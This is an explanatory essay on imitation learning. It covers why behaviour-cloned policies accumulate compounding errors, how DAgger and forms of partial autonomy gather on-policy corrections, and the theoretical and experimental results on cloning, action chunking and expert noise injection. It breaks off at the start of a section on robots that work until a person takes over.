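# Granting AI systems partial autonomy in training so that their own errors can be corrected

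## How a learner's own actions decide which mistakes can be corrected

Many AI systems act in sequences, where each action helps determine what the system faces next. A self-driving car adjusts its steering many times a second, and a language model writes an answer one word fragment at a time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's autonomy as its capacity to perceive its surroundings and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, and stresses that the robot's own movements shape the sensory data it works from. A mistake therefore does immediate harm and also changes the situations that follow. Developers who want a system to recover from its mistakes need examples of those later situations.

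When a car drifts towards the kerb, the driver should steer gently back. Any competent driver could demonstrate this, but competent drivers seldom drift that far, so many hours of their driving may contain hardly any examples of it. Pomerleau described this problem in 1991 in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. His network, ALVINN, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University after a few minutes of imitating a human driver. The human kept to the middle of the road, so the raw training images never showed the van out of position, although the network was bound to stray a little once it drove alone. Twenty-five years later, the chip maker NVIDIA collected about 72 hours of human driving for a larger network, and its paper *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* also warns that a car trained only on human driving slowly drifts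 off the road.

### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of data

A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from start to finish, in which each action affects what comes next. A task's *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps in it. Even a short task can have a long horizon. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) trained a policy that makes 20 decisions a second in a driving simulator, so one minute of driving has a horizon of T = 1,200.

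*On-policy data* come from situations that the policy in training reached by its own actions. *Off-policy data* come from situations that someone or something else reached, such as a human expert or an older version of the system. It makes no difference who supplies the right answer. If a policy steers a car towards the kerb and a human then records the correct steering for that spot, the example is on-policy even though a human supplied the steering angle.

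The simplest use of expert recordings is *behaviour cloning*, in which developers train a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions, with no rollouts of its own. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes this as ordinary supervised learning, with training used to find the network settings that minimise the average gap between the policy's actions and the expert's across the situations the expert visited. In use, the policy encounters situations that its own actions bring about. Its errors therefore produce a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters in use.

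The causes Santana lists for the start of this process include a network too small to reproduce the expert's choices, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and delays in the controls. Any of them can put the system in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the policy is slightly less accurate, so the next deviation is larger. Because of this *compounding error*, a policy can match an expert closely on recorded situations and still fail at the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, gives the example of a misaligned grasp, after which the robot's camera shows a scene that no demonstration contained.

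### A predictor that copies itself

A toy case shows how large the effect can get. Suppose the correct output is always zero. A predictor copies the previous output, but with probability e it flips the result to the wrong value. During training, the previous output always comes from the record and is always correct, so the predictor's error rate is e. With e = 0.01, it should make about one mistake in a hundred steps.

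In use, the predictor copies its own last output. After one flip it is wrong, and it stays wrong until another flip happens to put it right. Write p_t for the chance of being wrong at step t. There are two ways to be wrong: the last output was wrong and no flip occurred, or the last output was right and a flip did occur. So

p_t = (1 − e) p_(t−1) + e (1 − p_(t−1)) = e + (1 − 2e) p_(t−1)

and, starting from a correct output (p_0 = 0),

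p_t = (1 − (1 − 2e)^t) / 2.

Adding this up over T steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e).

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this closed form in a footnote and credit the example to Kääriäinen. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is about 28.7, against 1 if every step started from the correct previous output. Doubling the horizon from ten steps to twenty more than triples the expected mistakes, from about 0.52 to about 1.86. By step 100 the predictor is wrong 43 per cent of the time, and its error rate is approaching 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

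More records of the same kind would not help. The previous output and the correct output agree in every record, so the data cannot distinguish a rule that copies the previous output from one that works out the answer. Driving software can have the same fault. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, describe a driving network from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, that received the car's recent motion as an input. They warn that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. In the recordings, an expert had already begun to brake. When the network is driving, nobody has done so, and a network that had learned this rule would drive through the stop sign. To prevent this, they hid the motion history in half of the training examples.

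The toy case is harsher than most real tasks in one way, because the predictor can judge its current state only from its own last output, whereas a car near the kerb still has a camera. It is too mild in another way, because every wrong output is equally bad. A car that keeps drifting eventually hits something, and some mistakes cannot be undone at all.

### Why the learner has to err

Adding more expert data can help surprisingly little. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that a cloned policy fell off the track about as often however many laps of human driving they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., their cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data didn't show what to do right beside one. At Waymo, Bansal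 and colleagues had 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days at the wheel, and pure imitation still produced a policy that would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it.

The data that would correct a learner's mistakes come from the situations those mistakes create, and the direct way to reach those situations is to let the learner act before it is reliable. In *InfraVLA* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, the policy runs until it has strayed a set distance from a demonstrated path. A supervisor takes over at a random point between when the policy began to stray and when it crossed that limit, then drives back to the path. Only the drive back, which a good driver left alone would almost never record, goes into the training data.

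Developers can sometimes fabricate the situation that a mistake would lead to, so the learner doesn't have to make the mistake itself. Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and adjusted the steering to match. That gave ALVINN 14 off-centre views for every real one while the van stayed in the middle of the road. NVIDIA used two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, for much the same purpose. Bansal and colleagues distorted recorded journeys by moving the car up to half a metre in each direction and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back. They kept distorted journeys that ran into other vehicles, so that the network could train on collisions without any real ones. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) calls this kind of perturbation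 the established response in driving.

However, it depends on someone being able to guess which errors the policy will make and compute the right response to them. Both are easy when a car is a metre off centre, but hard when a software agent has spent half an hour building on a misreading of its instructions.

Wider expert coverage can also do much to help a policy correct its mistakes. Kieto's policy learned from only 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot, yet it drove for hours without a collision and recovered from some large deviations. However, Kieto only observed these recoveries, without measuring them in a controlled test, and the car was alone on the road. The recordings also began off centre, by up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees, and the policy received the position of the lane's centre line directly from the simulator's map. Both probably made drifting less of a departure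 from the training data than it would be for a policy with only a camera.

Recent theory is also more favorable to cloning. The older analysis allowed for errors that grow with the square of the horizon. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues showing that the apparent gap between cloning and on-policy methods disappears if the learner can accurately represent the expert's policy. The 2026 paper studies learners that cannot, such as a small network trained to imitate a large one. If such a learner can consult the expert in the situations its own actions lead to, it only needs to represent how good each action is, which is often easier than representing the expert's full policy. With recordings alone, this is possible only under stronger assumptions.

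The quality of the expert matters too. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose actions contain random errors, as a partly trained teacher model's might. If the expert makes more than about one error per attempt at the task, the number of recordings needed to match an error-free expert grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps in the task. If the learner can consult the same faulty expert in situations it has reached itself, the data needed grow only polynomially. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the errors of a policy trained to copy an expert can grow exponentially with the horizon even in a stable system, although expert data with good coverage avoid this.

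So the case for letting a learner make mistakes is strongest when the learner is weaker than its expert, the expert is unreliable, or the recordings leave gaps that nobody can fill deliberately. Most working systems probably meet at least one of these conditions.

### Forms of partial autonomy

Developers can usually choose something between no autonomy and full autonomy. *Partial autonomy* is permission to act within limits, such as under a supervisor, in a simulator, with restricted powers or with a small group of users. These arrangements differ in how much they expose people and property to the policy's errors.

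In *shadow mode*, developers run a policy on live inputs and record what it would do, without letting it act. In a car, a human driver stays in control, so the policy's errors have no effect on the road, but the data are also off-policy. Developers can see that the policy would have steered towards the kerb, but because the car never gets there, they cannot see what the policy would have done next.

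Training can also use *outputs nobody acts on*. When a language model writes a practice answer during training, each word depends on the words already written, including the wrong ones, so the answer is a real rollout. A person or a program scores the answer, and nobody relies on it. This produces on-policy data at very little risk to outsiders, but it suits only actions that are harmless until somebody uses them.

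In *simulation*, the learner's actions have consequences, but a crash wastes only computing time. NVIDIA tested its steering network on recorded video, shifting each frame to show what the camera would have seen had the network been steering. When the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane's centre, the simulator put it back. The weakness of simulation is that it may not match reality. ALVINN was first trained on artificial road images, and when those roads curved less than the real one, the network failed on sharp bends.

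With *real action under a supervisor*, the policy controls an actual machine while a person stands ready to take over. An *intervention* is taking control from a running policy to prevent or correct an error. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on the job, an operator sets out the objects for each attempt and steps in when the policy fails. Because the operator's time is scarce, *Mulligan* starts new attempts from positions where the robot has failed before. On three real and two simulated tasks, the policy improved faster this way than when practice was spread evenly. The supervisor's attention and reaction time limit how much protection supervision provides.

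In a *limited release*, nobody watches every step, but other limits remain, such as a few users, a small area or a short list of permitted actions. If developers widen those limits as evidence accumulates, it becomes a *staged release*. In *unsupervised action*, nobody is ready to intervene and few limits remain. Developers learn of errors afterwards, from logs, complaints or accidents.

This order ranks exposure, not the usefulness of the data. A language model can learn about its own mistakes from a practice answer that nobody outside the laboratory reads. A million miles of driving in shadow mode, however, may include no case of a car recovering from an error the policy made.

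### Four questions to ask of each case

Whether a particular grant of autonomy made sense depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What autonomy did the developers grant? The label matters less than the details: which actions took effect, for how long, and who could stop them.
2. What did the resulting data correct? A good answer names an error that the policy made and that the existing data did not cover.
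3. Who bore the cost of the errors? It may have been the developer, a paid operator, a customer or a passer-by.
4. What safer data could have replaced it? Candidates include fabricated situations, wider expert recordings and any less exposed form of autonomy.

Who should bear the harm from a system's errors depends partly on who consented to the risk. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that introducing a technology with little operating experience into society amounts to a social experiment, even after careful efforts to foresee its effects. Medical researchers ask their subjects for informed consent, but developers may be unable to identify everyone at risk, and asking each person would let any one of them veto something that could benefit many others. The facts a reasonable person would want before agreeing may also not be known yet.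 Van de Poel therefore turns to the broader principles behind medical consent: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. Under those principles, it matters a good deal whether an error harms an operator who took the job knowing the risks or a pedestrian who never heard of the trial.

The question about safer data is counterfactual, and hindsight makes it look easier than it was. Shifting some pictures to the left seems obvious once the policy is known to drift to the right. Answering it fairly requires considering what the developers could have predicted before the policy acted, and whether a cheaper form of autonomy, such as a week in a simulator, would have revealed the same error.

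## DAgger: an expert corrects the learner where the learner went

One way to get examples of recovery is to let the learner act and ask an expert what the right action would have been at each point. Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this in 2011, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert doesn't have to take control, and the algorithm adds each answer to the training data even if the learner goes on to fail.

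Unlike behaviour cloning, DAgger requires letting an unreliable policy act and having an expert who can label the situations that policy reaches. Theorists have since debated when the benefits justify these requirements.

### The algorithm line by line

The published algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Pick any policy as the first learner.
3. In round i, combine the expert and the current learner into an acting policy, π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. Here π* is the expert's policy, π̂_i is the learner, and β_i (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner does.
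4. Run the acting policy for T steps, as many times as the budget allows.
5. List every situation these runs reached, and pair each one with the action the expert would take there.
6. Add the new pairs to the dataset and keep all the old ones.
7. Train the next learner on the whole dataset, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
8. After N rounds, compare the learners on validation runs and keep the best.

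The learner's own actions never enter the dataset as examples to copy. They only determine which situations the expert has to label.

Because step 6 keeps all the data, each new learner is trained on the situations that all its predecessors reached. In each round, DAgger chooses the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far, a rule called *follow the leader*. Under certain conditions this rule is *no-regret*, which means that if each learner is scored on the situations from its own round, the average score comes close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one learner must do as well as the average, so if some policy could fit the whole dataset well, at least one learner does well in the situations it reaches itself. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which training a deep network generally doesn't have, so for most modern systems the result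 is only a guide.

### How beta sets the learner's autonomy

Beta controls how much autonomy the learner gets. Ross and colleagues usually set it to 1 in the first round, so that round consists of ordinary expert recordings. Developers can then drop it to 0 and let the learner take every action, or lower it gradually with β_i = p^(i−1). With p = 0.5, the expert takes half the actions in round two and about 0.2 per cent by round ten. With p = 0.9, the expert still takes 39 per cent in round ten and 14 per cent in round twenty. The theory requires only that beta's average over the rounds shrink towards zero.

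If the expert makes each decision with probability β = 0.5 and there are five decisions a second, the learner has a 1 in 32 chance of acting alone for the next full second, so small drifts seldom have time to grow. This protects whatever the policy controls, but the data then mostly show a learner that the expert keeps rescuing. Ross and colleagues show that the situations in these data differ from those the learner would reach alone by at most 2Tβ on a scale from 0 to 2, where T is the number of decisions in a run. With T = 100, this bound is informative only when β is below 0.01, and at β = 0.01 the learner already completes 37 per cent of its runs without help. Developers therefore get the most faithful data about a learner's mistakes when the expert has almost stopped acting.

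Later versions of DAgger also let developers control the mix of expert and learner actions. *Data-Efficient Multitask DAgger* (2025), which trains one camera-based policy on several tasks, lets developers start with mostly expert actions for safety. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the same mix for language-model agents, with a teacher policy as the expert.

Random switching works better with a software expert than with a human one. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) warns that constant switching makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for human experts to give useful corrections. Many robotics teams therefore let the person decide when to take over.

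### What one mistake costs if the expert takes over

Suppose each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, so a run of T = 100 steps has a total penalty of at most 100. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's. In behaviour cloning, developers measure ε in situations the expert reached, and the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain informally why the bound grows with the square of T. The policy makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it incurs a loss of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, multiplying this probability by the resulting loss and summing over t gives an expected loss of about 4.9, roughly half the bound of 10.

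It is pessimistic to assume that the learner is completely lost after a mistake. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action by the learner can cause if the expert acts for the rest of the run. A *recoverable mistake* is one whose cost stays small if a competent actor takes over afterwards, so u is small when every mistake the learner might make is recoverable. For example, an expert can correct a kart that drifts towards the kerb with a few steps of steering. If the kart drives off a cliff in a game that never puts it back, all the remaining steps are lost.

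If ε is instead measured in situations that the *learner* reached, Ross and colleagues prove that the excess cost is at most uTε. Their proof uses J_k, the expected cost when the learner takes the first k actions and the expert takes the rest, so J_0 is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's. J_(k−1) and J_k differ only in who acts at step k, since in both cases the learner takes every earlier action and the expert takes every later one. The learner's choice at step k adds at most u if it differs from the expert's, and nothing otherwise. The chance of disagreement averages ε over the T steps, so J_T exceeds J_0 by at most uTε.

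With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the bounds are

- T²ε = 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10 for behaviour cloning, and
- uTε = 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 for a policy with the same error rate on its own path.

If u rises to 100, the second bound is also 10. When the expert cannot repair a mistake, the learner gains little from visiting the situations that follow it.

The comparison is a little too favourable to DAgger, because the two values of ε come from different situations. A policy that errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's path may err far more often on its own path. In this example, its error rate could rise fifty-fold, to 5 per cent, before DAgger's bound was no longer the lower of the two. The full theorem for DAgger also adds a constant to uTε, and that constant could easily exceed 0.2. The theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, ignoring logarithmic factors.

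The bound covers only the policy that training produces and does not limit the damage done during training, which is a more important limitation for anyone deciding how much autonomy to grant. The definition of u assumes that an expert takes over after one wrong action, but during training with β = 0 nobody takes over, and an early learner can fail for an entire run.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

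Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, Super Tux Kart, where such failures did no harm. The learner was a simple linear rule that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering value five times a second. A human expert supplied the correct joystick positions. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and after the first round the learner did all the driving. Training on extra laps of expert driving had not reduced the number of falls. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 it stopped falling. With an earlier method called SMILe, which also trains on the learner's path but then picks at random among several policies at each step, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

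The track floats in space, so a fall would normally end the race. The game made falls recoverable by putting the kart back in the middle of the track. The same experiment with a real vehicle would need a supervisor or a barrier to keep mistakes recoverable.

For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so labelling took only computing time. The learner chose which of four buttons to press, again five times a second. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 examples, and the score was the average distance Mario travelled on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's later learners got past the obstacles that had trapped the cloned player, because by then the expert had labelled many moments when Mario was right beside an obstacle.

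The two beta schedules did almost equally well. Halving beta each round (p = 0.5) gave an average distance of 3,030, against 2,980 when the learner had full control after round one. Ross and colleagues suggest that early learners acting alone spent much of their time stuck in one place, which filled the dataset with near-copies of the same scene. An occasional expert action freed Mario, so the runs reached other scenes as well. This explanation is plausible, but the gap is under 2 per cent and p = 0.5 was the best of nine values tried. The result for p = 0.9 is clearer. Learning was much slower, and the policy was still improving when the experiment ended, because so much help from the expert delayed the learner's contact with its own mistakes.

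In a third experiment, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. Accuracy was 82 per cent without that clue, 83.6 per cent when the program was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger, which trained it with its own guesses. Only 26 of the 154 inputs described the previous letter, and the rest were pixels that the guesses could not change. The program therefore had less to gain from on-policy data than the program that played Mario.

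### When expert recordings are enough

These experiments show that DAgger beat particular forms of cloning on particular tasks, but not that every method limited to expert recordings must do worse. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reopened that question by analysing cloning with *logarithmic loss*. For each recorded situation, the penalty is log(1/q), where q is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. The penalty is about 0.7 when q is 0.5 and about 4.6 when q is 0.01. Developers use the same loss to train language models.

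Their strongest result rests on three assumptions. The learner's *policy class*, the set of policies it can represent, must contain the expert's policy (*realizability*). The expert must be deterministic, always acting the same way in the same situation. The learner's policy must share its parameters across steps, as when one network makes the decision at every step.

The table gives their bounds, without constants, on how far the cloned policy falls short of the expert. Here n is the number of recorded expert runs, R is the largest total reward in a run, K is the number of policies in the class, and k is the largest number of rules available at any step.

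| Rewards | Parameters shared across steps | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: total reward at most R, however long the run | R log K / n | T R log k / n |
| Dense: up to 1 per step, so R = T | T log K / n | T² log k / n |

With shared parameters and sparse rewards, the bound on cloning's shortfall does not depend on the horizon T. With dense rewards it grows in proportion to T, and part of that growth is unavoidable because a longer run has more reward to lose. In the same terms, the standard bound for DAgger is uT log K / n, which is no better than cloning's unless u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which every algorithm has a shortfall at least proportional to T/n, even if it can query the expert along its own path.

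Errors don't compound here because the learner's and the expert's runs are identical until they first disagree, provided both start from the same place and face the same random events. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so it can be estimated from recordings of the expert. If the learner never disagrees with the expert during a run, it never reaches an unfamiliar situation.

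The older bound of T²ε comes from treating errors as both widespread and hard to detect, two worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose a policy errs on 0.1 per cent of steps in runs of 100 steps. If its errors are isolated, about one run in ten contains one, and each may ruin the run, but a modest set of recordings would reveal them. If the errors cluster, the policy may err throughout one run in a thousand and be perfect in the rest. Such errors are hard to detect in a limited set of recordings, but they spoil few runs.

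Foster and colleagues tested this prediction with cloned policies in four simulated tasks, varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaling the expert's total reward to 1 throughout. In Walker2d, where a stick figure learns to walk, the shortfall hardly depended on the horizon. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples. But in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, performance got worse as the sequences grew. The researchers attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complicated with length, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose. A grid-based driving task showed the same pattern more mildly.

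Each imitator had the same network design as its expert, which guaranteed that the expert's policy was among those the imitator could represent. Researchers can't guarantee this when the expert is a human driver. The experiments compared different horizons and loss functions, but they didn't compare cloning with DAgger.

Foster and colleagues note limits to the result. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on some fraction of steps, a per-step analysis again multiplies that error by the horizon. With T = R = 100 and an unavoidable mismatch of 0.001, the bound is again about 10, before constants. With dense rewards, learning from an expert whose actions are partly random can take a number of runs proportional to T², and querying the expert does not remove that requirement.

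They also give a two-step problem in which interaction helps a great deal. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second step offers an easy way to correct any first action. A learner with only recordings has to reproduce the pattern, while one that can ask the expert about its own attempts can ignore the pattern and learn the correction. The example is artificial, as they admit, but it resembles many practical tasks in which copying every detail of an expert's style is harder than learning to repair the result.

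### When asking the expert doesn't help

Rajaraman and colleagues had reached a different limit four years earlier. They studied problems with a finite number of situations, in which the expert's rule may vary arbitrarily between situations and between steps. For any learning method, there is some such problem on which the learner falls short of the expert by at least about |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of situations, T is the number of steps in each run and N is the number of runs. This holds even if the learner acts for itself, queries the expert wherever it goes and changes its policy as it learns. Making runs ten times longer can therefore require a hundred times as many of them to keep the same shortfall.

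In this setting the learner can't generalise, so it has no information about what the expert would do in a situation it never visited during training, or where each action would lead. Rajaraman and colleagues build a problem in which reaching such a situation hurts performance for the rest of the run. Behaviour cloning with a deterministic expert already achieves the rate |S|T²/N, so in the worst case DAgger cannot improve on it.

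They also point out a gap in the earlier case against cloning. Ross and Bagnell had shown in 2010 that a policy with error rate ε could suffer a quadratic loss on a certain problem. But on that problem, cloning copies the expert perfectly after one demonstration. The example shows how much damage a given error rate can do, but not whether a sensible learner would have that error rate.

Either of two additional assumptions allows better results. The first is that mistakes are recoverable. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) cites results, including later work by Rajaraman's group, in which interactive learning needs far fewer samples than learning from recordings when u is much smaller than T. The second is that the learner knows exactly how the system responds to each action. When the expert is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues use this knowledge to reduce the error's growth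 from T² to T^(3/2), a tenfold reduction at T = 100 if constants are equal. An accurate simulator can therefore reduce compounding error in a setting where querying the expert does not, and it does so without exposing anyone to the learner's mistakes.

### Steering angles never match exactly

The argument that a learner stays safe until its first disagreement with the expert works for discrete actions, such as button presses, but fails for continuous ones, such as turning a steering wheel. If the expert turns the wheel by 10 degrees and the learner by 10.01, they have disagreed, and they will disagree at almost every later step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie make this precise in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A learner can estimate a smooth rule to within about 1/n after n examples and still have no chance of matching it exactly at a new point. Theorems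 that count exact matches therefore give no useful guarantee for continuous actions.

The important factor is instead whether small differences grow. Engineers call a system *stable* if the effect of a small disturbance fades over time, and the proof uses a strong version in which it fades exponentially. In the problems the three researchers construct, the system is stable both when nobody acts on it and when the expert controls it. Even so, the learner's error in use exceeds its error on expert data by a factor that grows as 1.05^T over T steps. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learned policy is.

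The learner fails because the expert's recordings are consistent with two different systems. Each system has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Taking no action would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. A learner that imitates the expert may therefore apply the wrong correction to its own small deviations, and each wrong correction makes the next deviation larger.

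This result applies however developers train on the recordings, including by offline reinforcement learning, but only if the learned policy is smooth, responds only to the current situation and has the same amount of randomness everywhere. Other policies can avoid the failure in the proof's particular examples. If the system is unstable without a controller, however, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for every method that learns only from ordinary expert runs, whatever kind of policy it learns, unless the expert data already spread widely enough around the usual path.

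### Avoiding learner rollouts with chunks or noise

Given that exception, it may be possible to change the expert's data instead of letting the learner act. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can work, and that changing the policy alone is enough if the system is stable.

The change to the policy is *action chunking*, in which the policy plans several actions and carries them all out before it observes the result, instead of observing after each one. Exponential growth in error comes from the policy reacting badly to its own deviations, which it cannot do during a chunk. It also cannot correct an error during a chunk, but if the system is stable when left alone, the deviation fades before the next observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the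 policy's error over a whole run stays within a constant factor of its error on expert data, however long the run is. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot hangs a tool. The policy received the full state of the simulation and learned from 100 runs of a deterministic expert, so hidden information could not explain any gain. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead without carrying out longer chunks mattered much less. A low-level controller that tracks the position of the robot's hand helps provide the stability the theorem needs. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

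Zhang and colleagues change the data for such systems with *expert noise injection*. The expert chooses an action, and the software adds a small random disturbance before carrying it out. The expert then responds to the result, so the recordings show recoveries from small errors.

The dataset records the actions the expert intended, without the noise, because otherwise the policy would learn to copy the noise. On HalfCheetah, noise that changed each part of the action by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, was catastrophic when developers recorded the disturbed actions but improved performance when they recorded the intended ones. The dataset also includes undisturbed runs, which make up half the data in the main theorem. Noise shifts the average path slightly, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs may be inaccurate on the path the expert would normally take.

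The random noise is added in every direction, but the system amplifies some disturbances and damps others, so the recordings vary most where the learner's own errors would grow fastest. The proof shows that, with a fixed noise level, the learner's error over a run is at most roughly T times its error on this mixed dataset, with no exponential growth. This requires the system and policies to be smooth and the expert to be able to steady the system after a disturbance.

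On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that adding enough noise to the expert's actions worked as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, plain noise was more reliable. DAgger sometimes did worse there because the learner's early runs were so poor that they took it into situations that weren't useful to learn from.

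This method is safer than DAgger for many physical systems because an expert is always in charge and the developers choose the size of the disturbance in advance. Somebody still has to sit in a machine that is being jolted on purpose, though, and Zhang and colleagues warn that noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. The method also covers only small errors near the expert's path. Random jolts to a competent hand would probably never produce a different kind of mistake, such as picking up the wrong tool. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction with the learner would add.

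### Does chunking work for the reason given?

Robotics developers already use action chunking widely, but its success may not confirm the theory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chunking works mainly because human demonstrators use memory. For example, a person may pause for a moment before lifting an object. A policy that receives only the last two camera images can't tell how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk of actions can carry the robot through it.

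To test this, they trained the same kind of policy on two simulated experts, one that used memory and one that responded only to the current situation. When the expert used no memory, success generally fell as the chunks got longer, and observing after every action worked best. On a furniture-assembly task, they also added corrections from a variant of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over. These corrections should have reduced compounding error, and therefore the benefit of long chunks, but they had much less effect than changing the expert's use of memory. Policies with a long enough record of past observations did best without chunked execution.

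Zhang's group found a benefit from chunks even with an expert that used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflicting results. The Zhang group's experiment used relatively few demonstrations, which would make compounding error worse. Its expert also succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and keeping only the successful demonstrations can make the expert's actions appear to depend on the past. Both hypotheses fit the view that compounding error matters most when data are scarce, and that memory matters more once developers have hundreds of demonstrations.

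In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) used twelve simulated manipulation tasks to test how errors develop. Goyal disturbed one action by about the size of a trained policy's usual error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and tracked whether the deviation grew. In most situations the effect was too small or too uncertain to classify. Where it was clear, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and clear shrinkage was rare overall. On three of the standard tasks, the median growth rate in the human demonstrations implies that a deviation gets 24 to 50 per cent larger over 24 steps.

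Letting the policy observe and choose again after the disturbance rarely made the deviation clearly shrink instead of grow, so seeing what went wrong doesn't seem to be enough for a cloned policy to correct itself. Goyal recommends training policies explicitly on deviations. The measurements suggest that the stability theorem explains less of chunking's success on these tasks than its proponents hoped, but they don't show that chunking fails. They also depend on how many steps one follows, because much of the growth comes early.

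### Which assumptions separate the results

The theorems are compatible because they describe different learning problems.

| Work | Main assumptions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | The expert can cheaply repair one mistake, and some policy fits the collected data well | Learning on the learner's path replaces T²ε with uTε |
| Foster and colleagues | The learner can represent the expert exactly and uses shared parameters | Querying the expert has no general advantage over recordings |
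| Rajaraman and colleagues | Each situation and step may need its own rule, and mistakes may be irreparable | Querying the expert cannot beat growth with T² |
| *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* | Actions are continuous, and expert runs stay close to one path | Recordings alone can lead to exponential growth in error |
| Zhang and colleagues | The system is stable alone (for chunks), or it is smooth and stable under the expert (for noise) | Developers can avoid exponential growth without learner rollouts |

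The first thing for a developer to check is often whether the learner can represent the expert. A robot can't if its camera misses something the demonstrator saw, and most small models can't represent the large models they imitate. Viano and colleagues also consider learners that can represent only how good each action is. They show that, unless stronger assumptions hold, any method that uses only recordings and never queries the expert needs an amount of data that grows with the number of situations or with the complexity of the expert's policy.

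DAgger does not make full use of its access to the expert, since it still tries to copy the expert's actions. Viano and colleagues therefore propose OVI, which queries the expert on the learner's path but learns which differences in action affect the final result. In simulated control tasks, they gave the expert a network 64 units wide and made the learner's network progressively narrower. Methods that learned from recordings received ten expert runs, and interactive methods received ten rounds of queries. OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings, and its lead was largest when the learner was much smaller than the expert. However, for a fixed total reward, the number of expert queries in its theoretical guarantee grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so doubling the length of the task multiplies that number by 32.

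## Robots that work until a person takes over

DAgger's expert has to name the right action at every step while the learner does something else. A planning program can do this easily, but it is a strange task for a person. In a car, for example, the driver would have to keep turning a disconnected steering wheel to the correct angle while a half-trained network steered.

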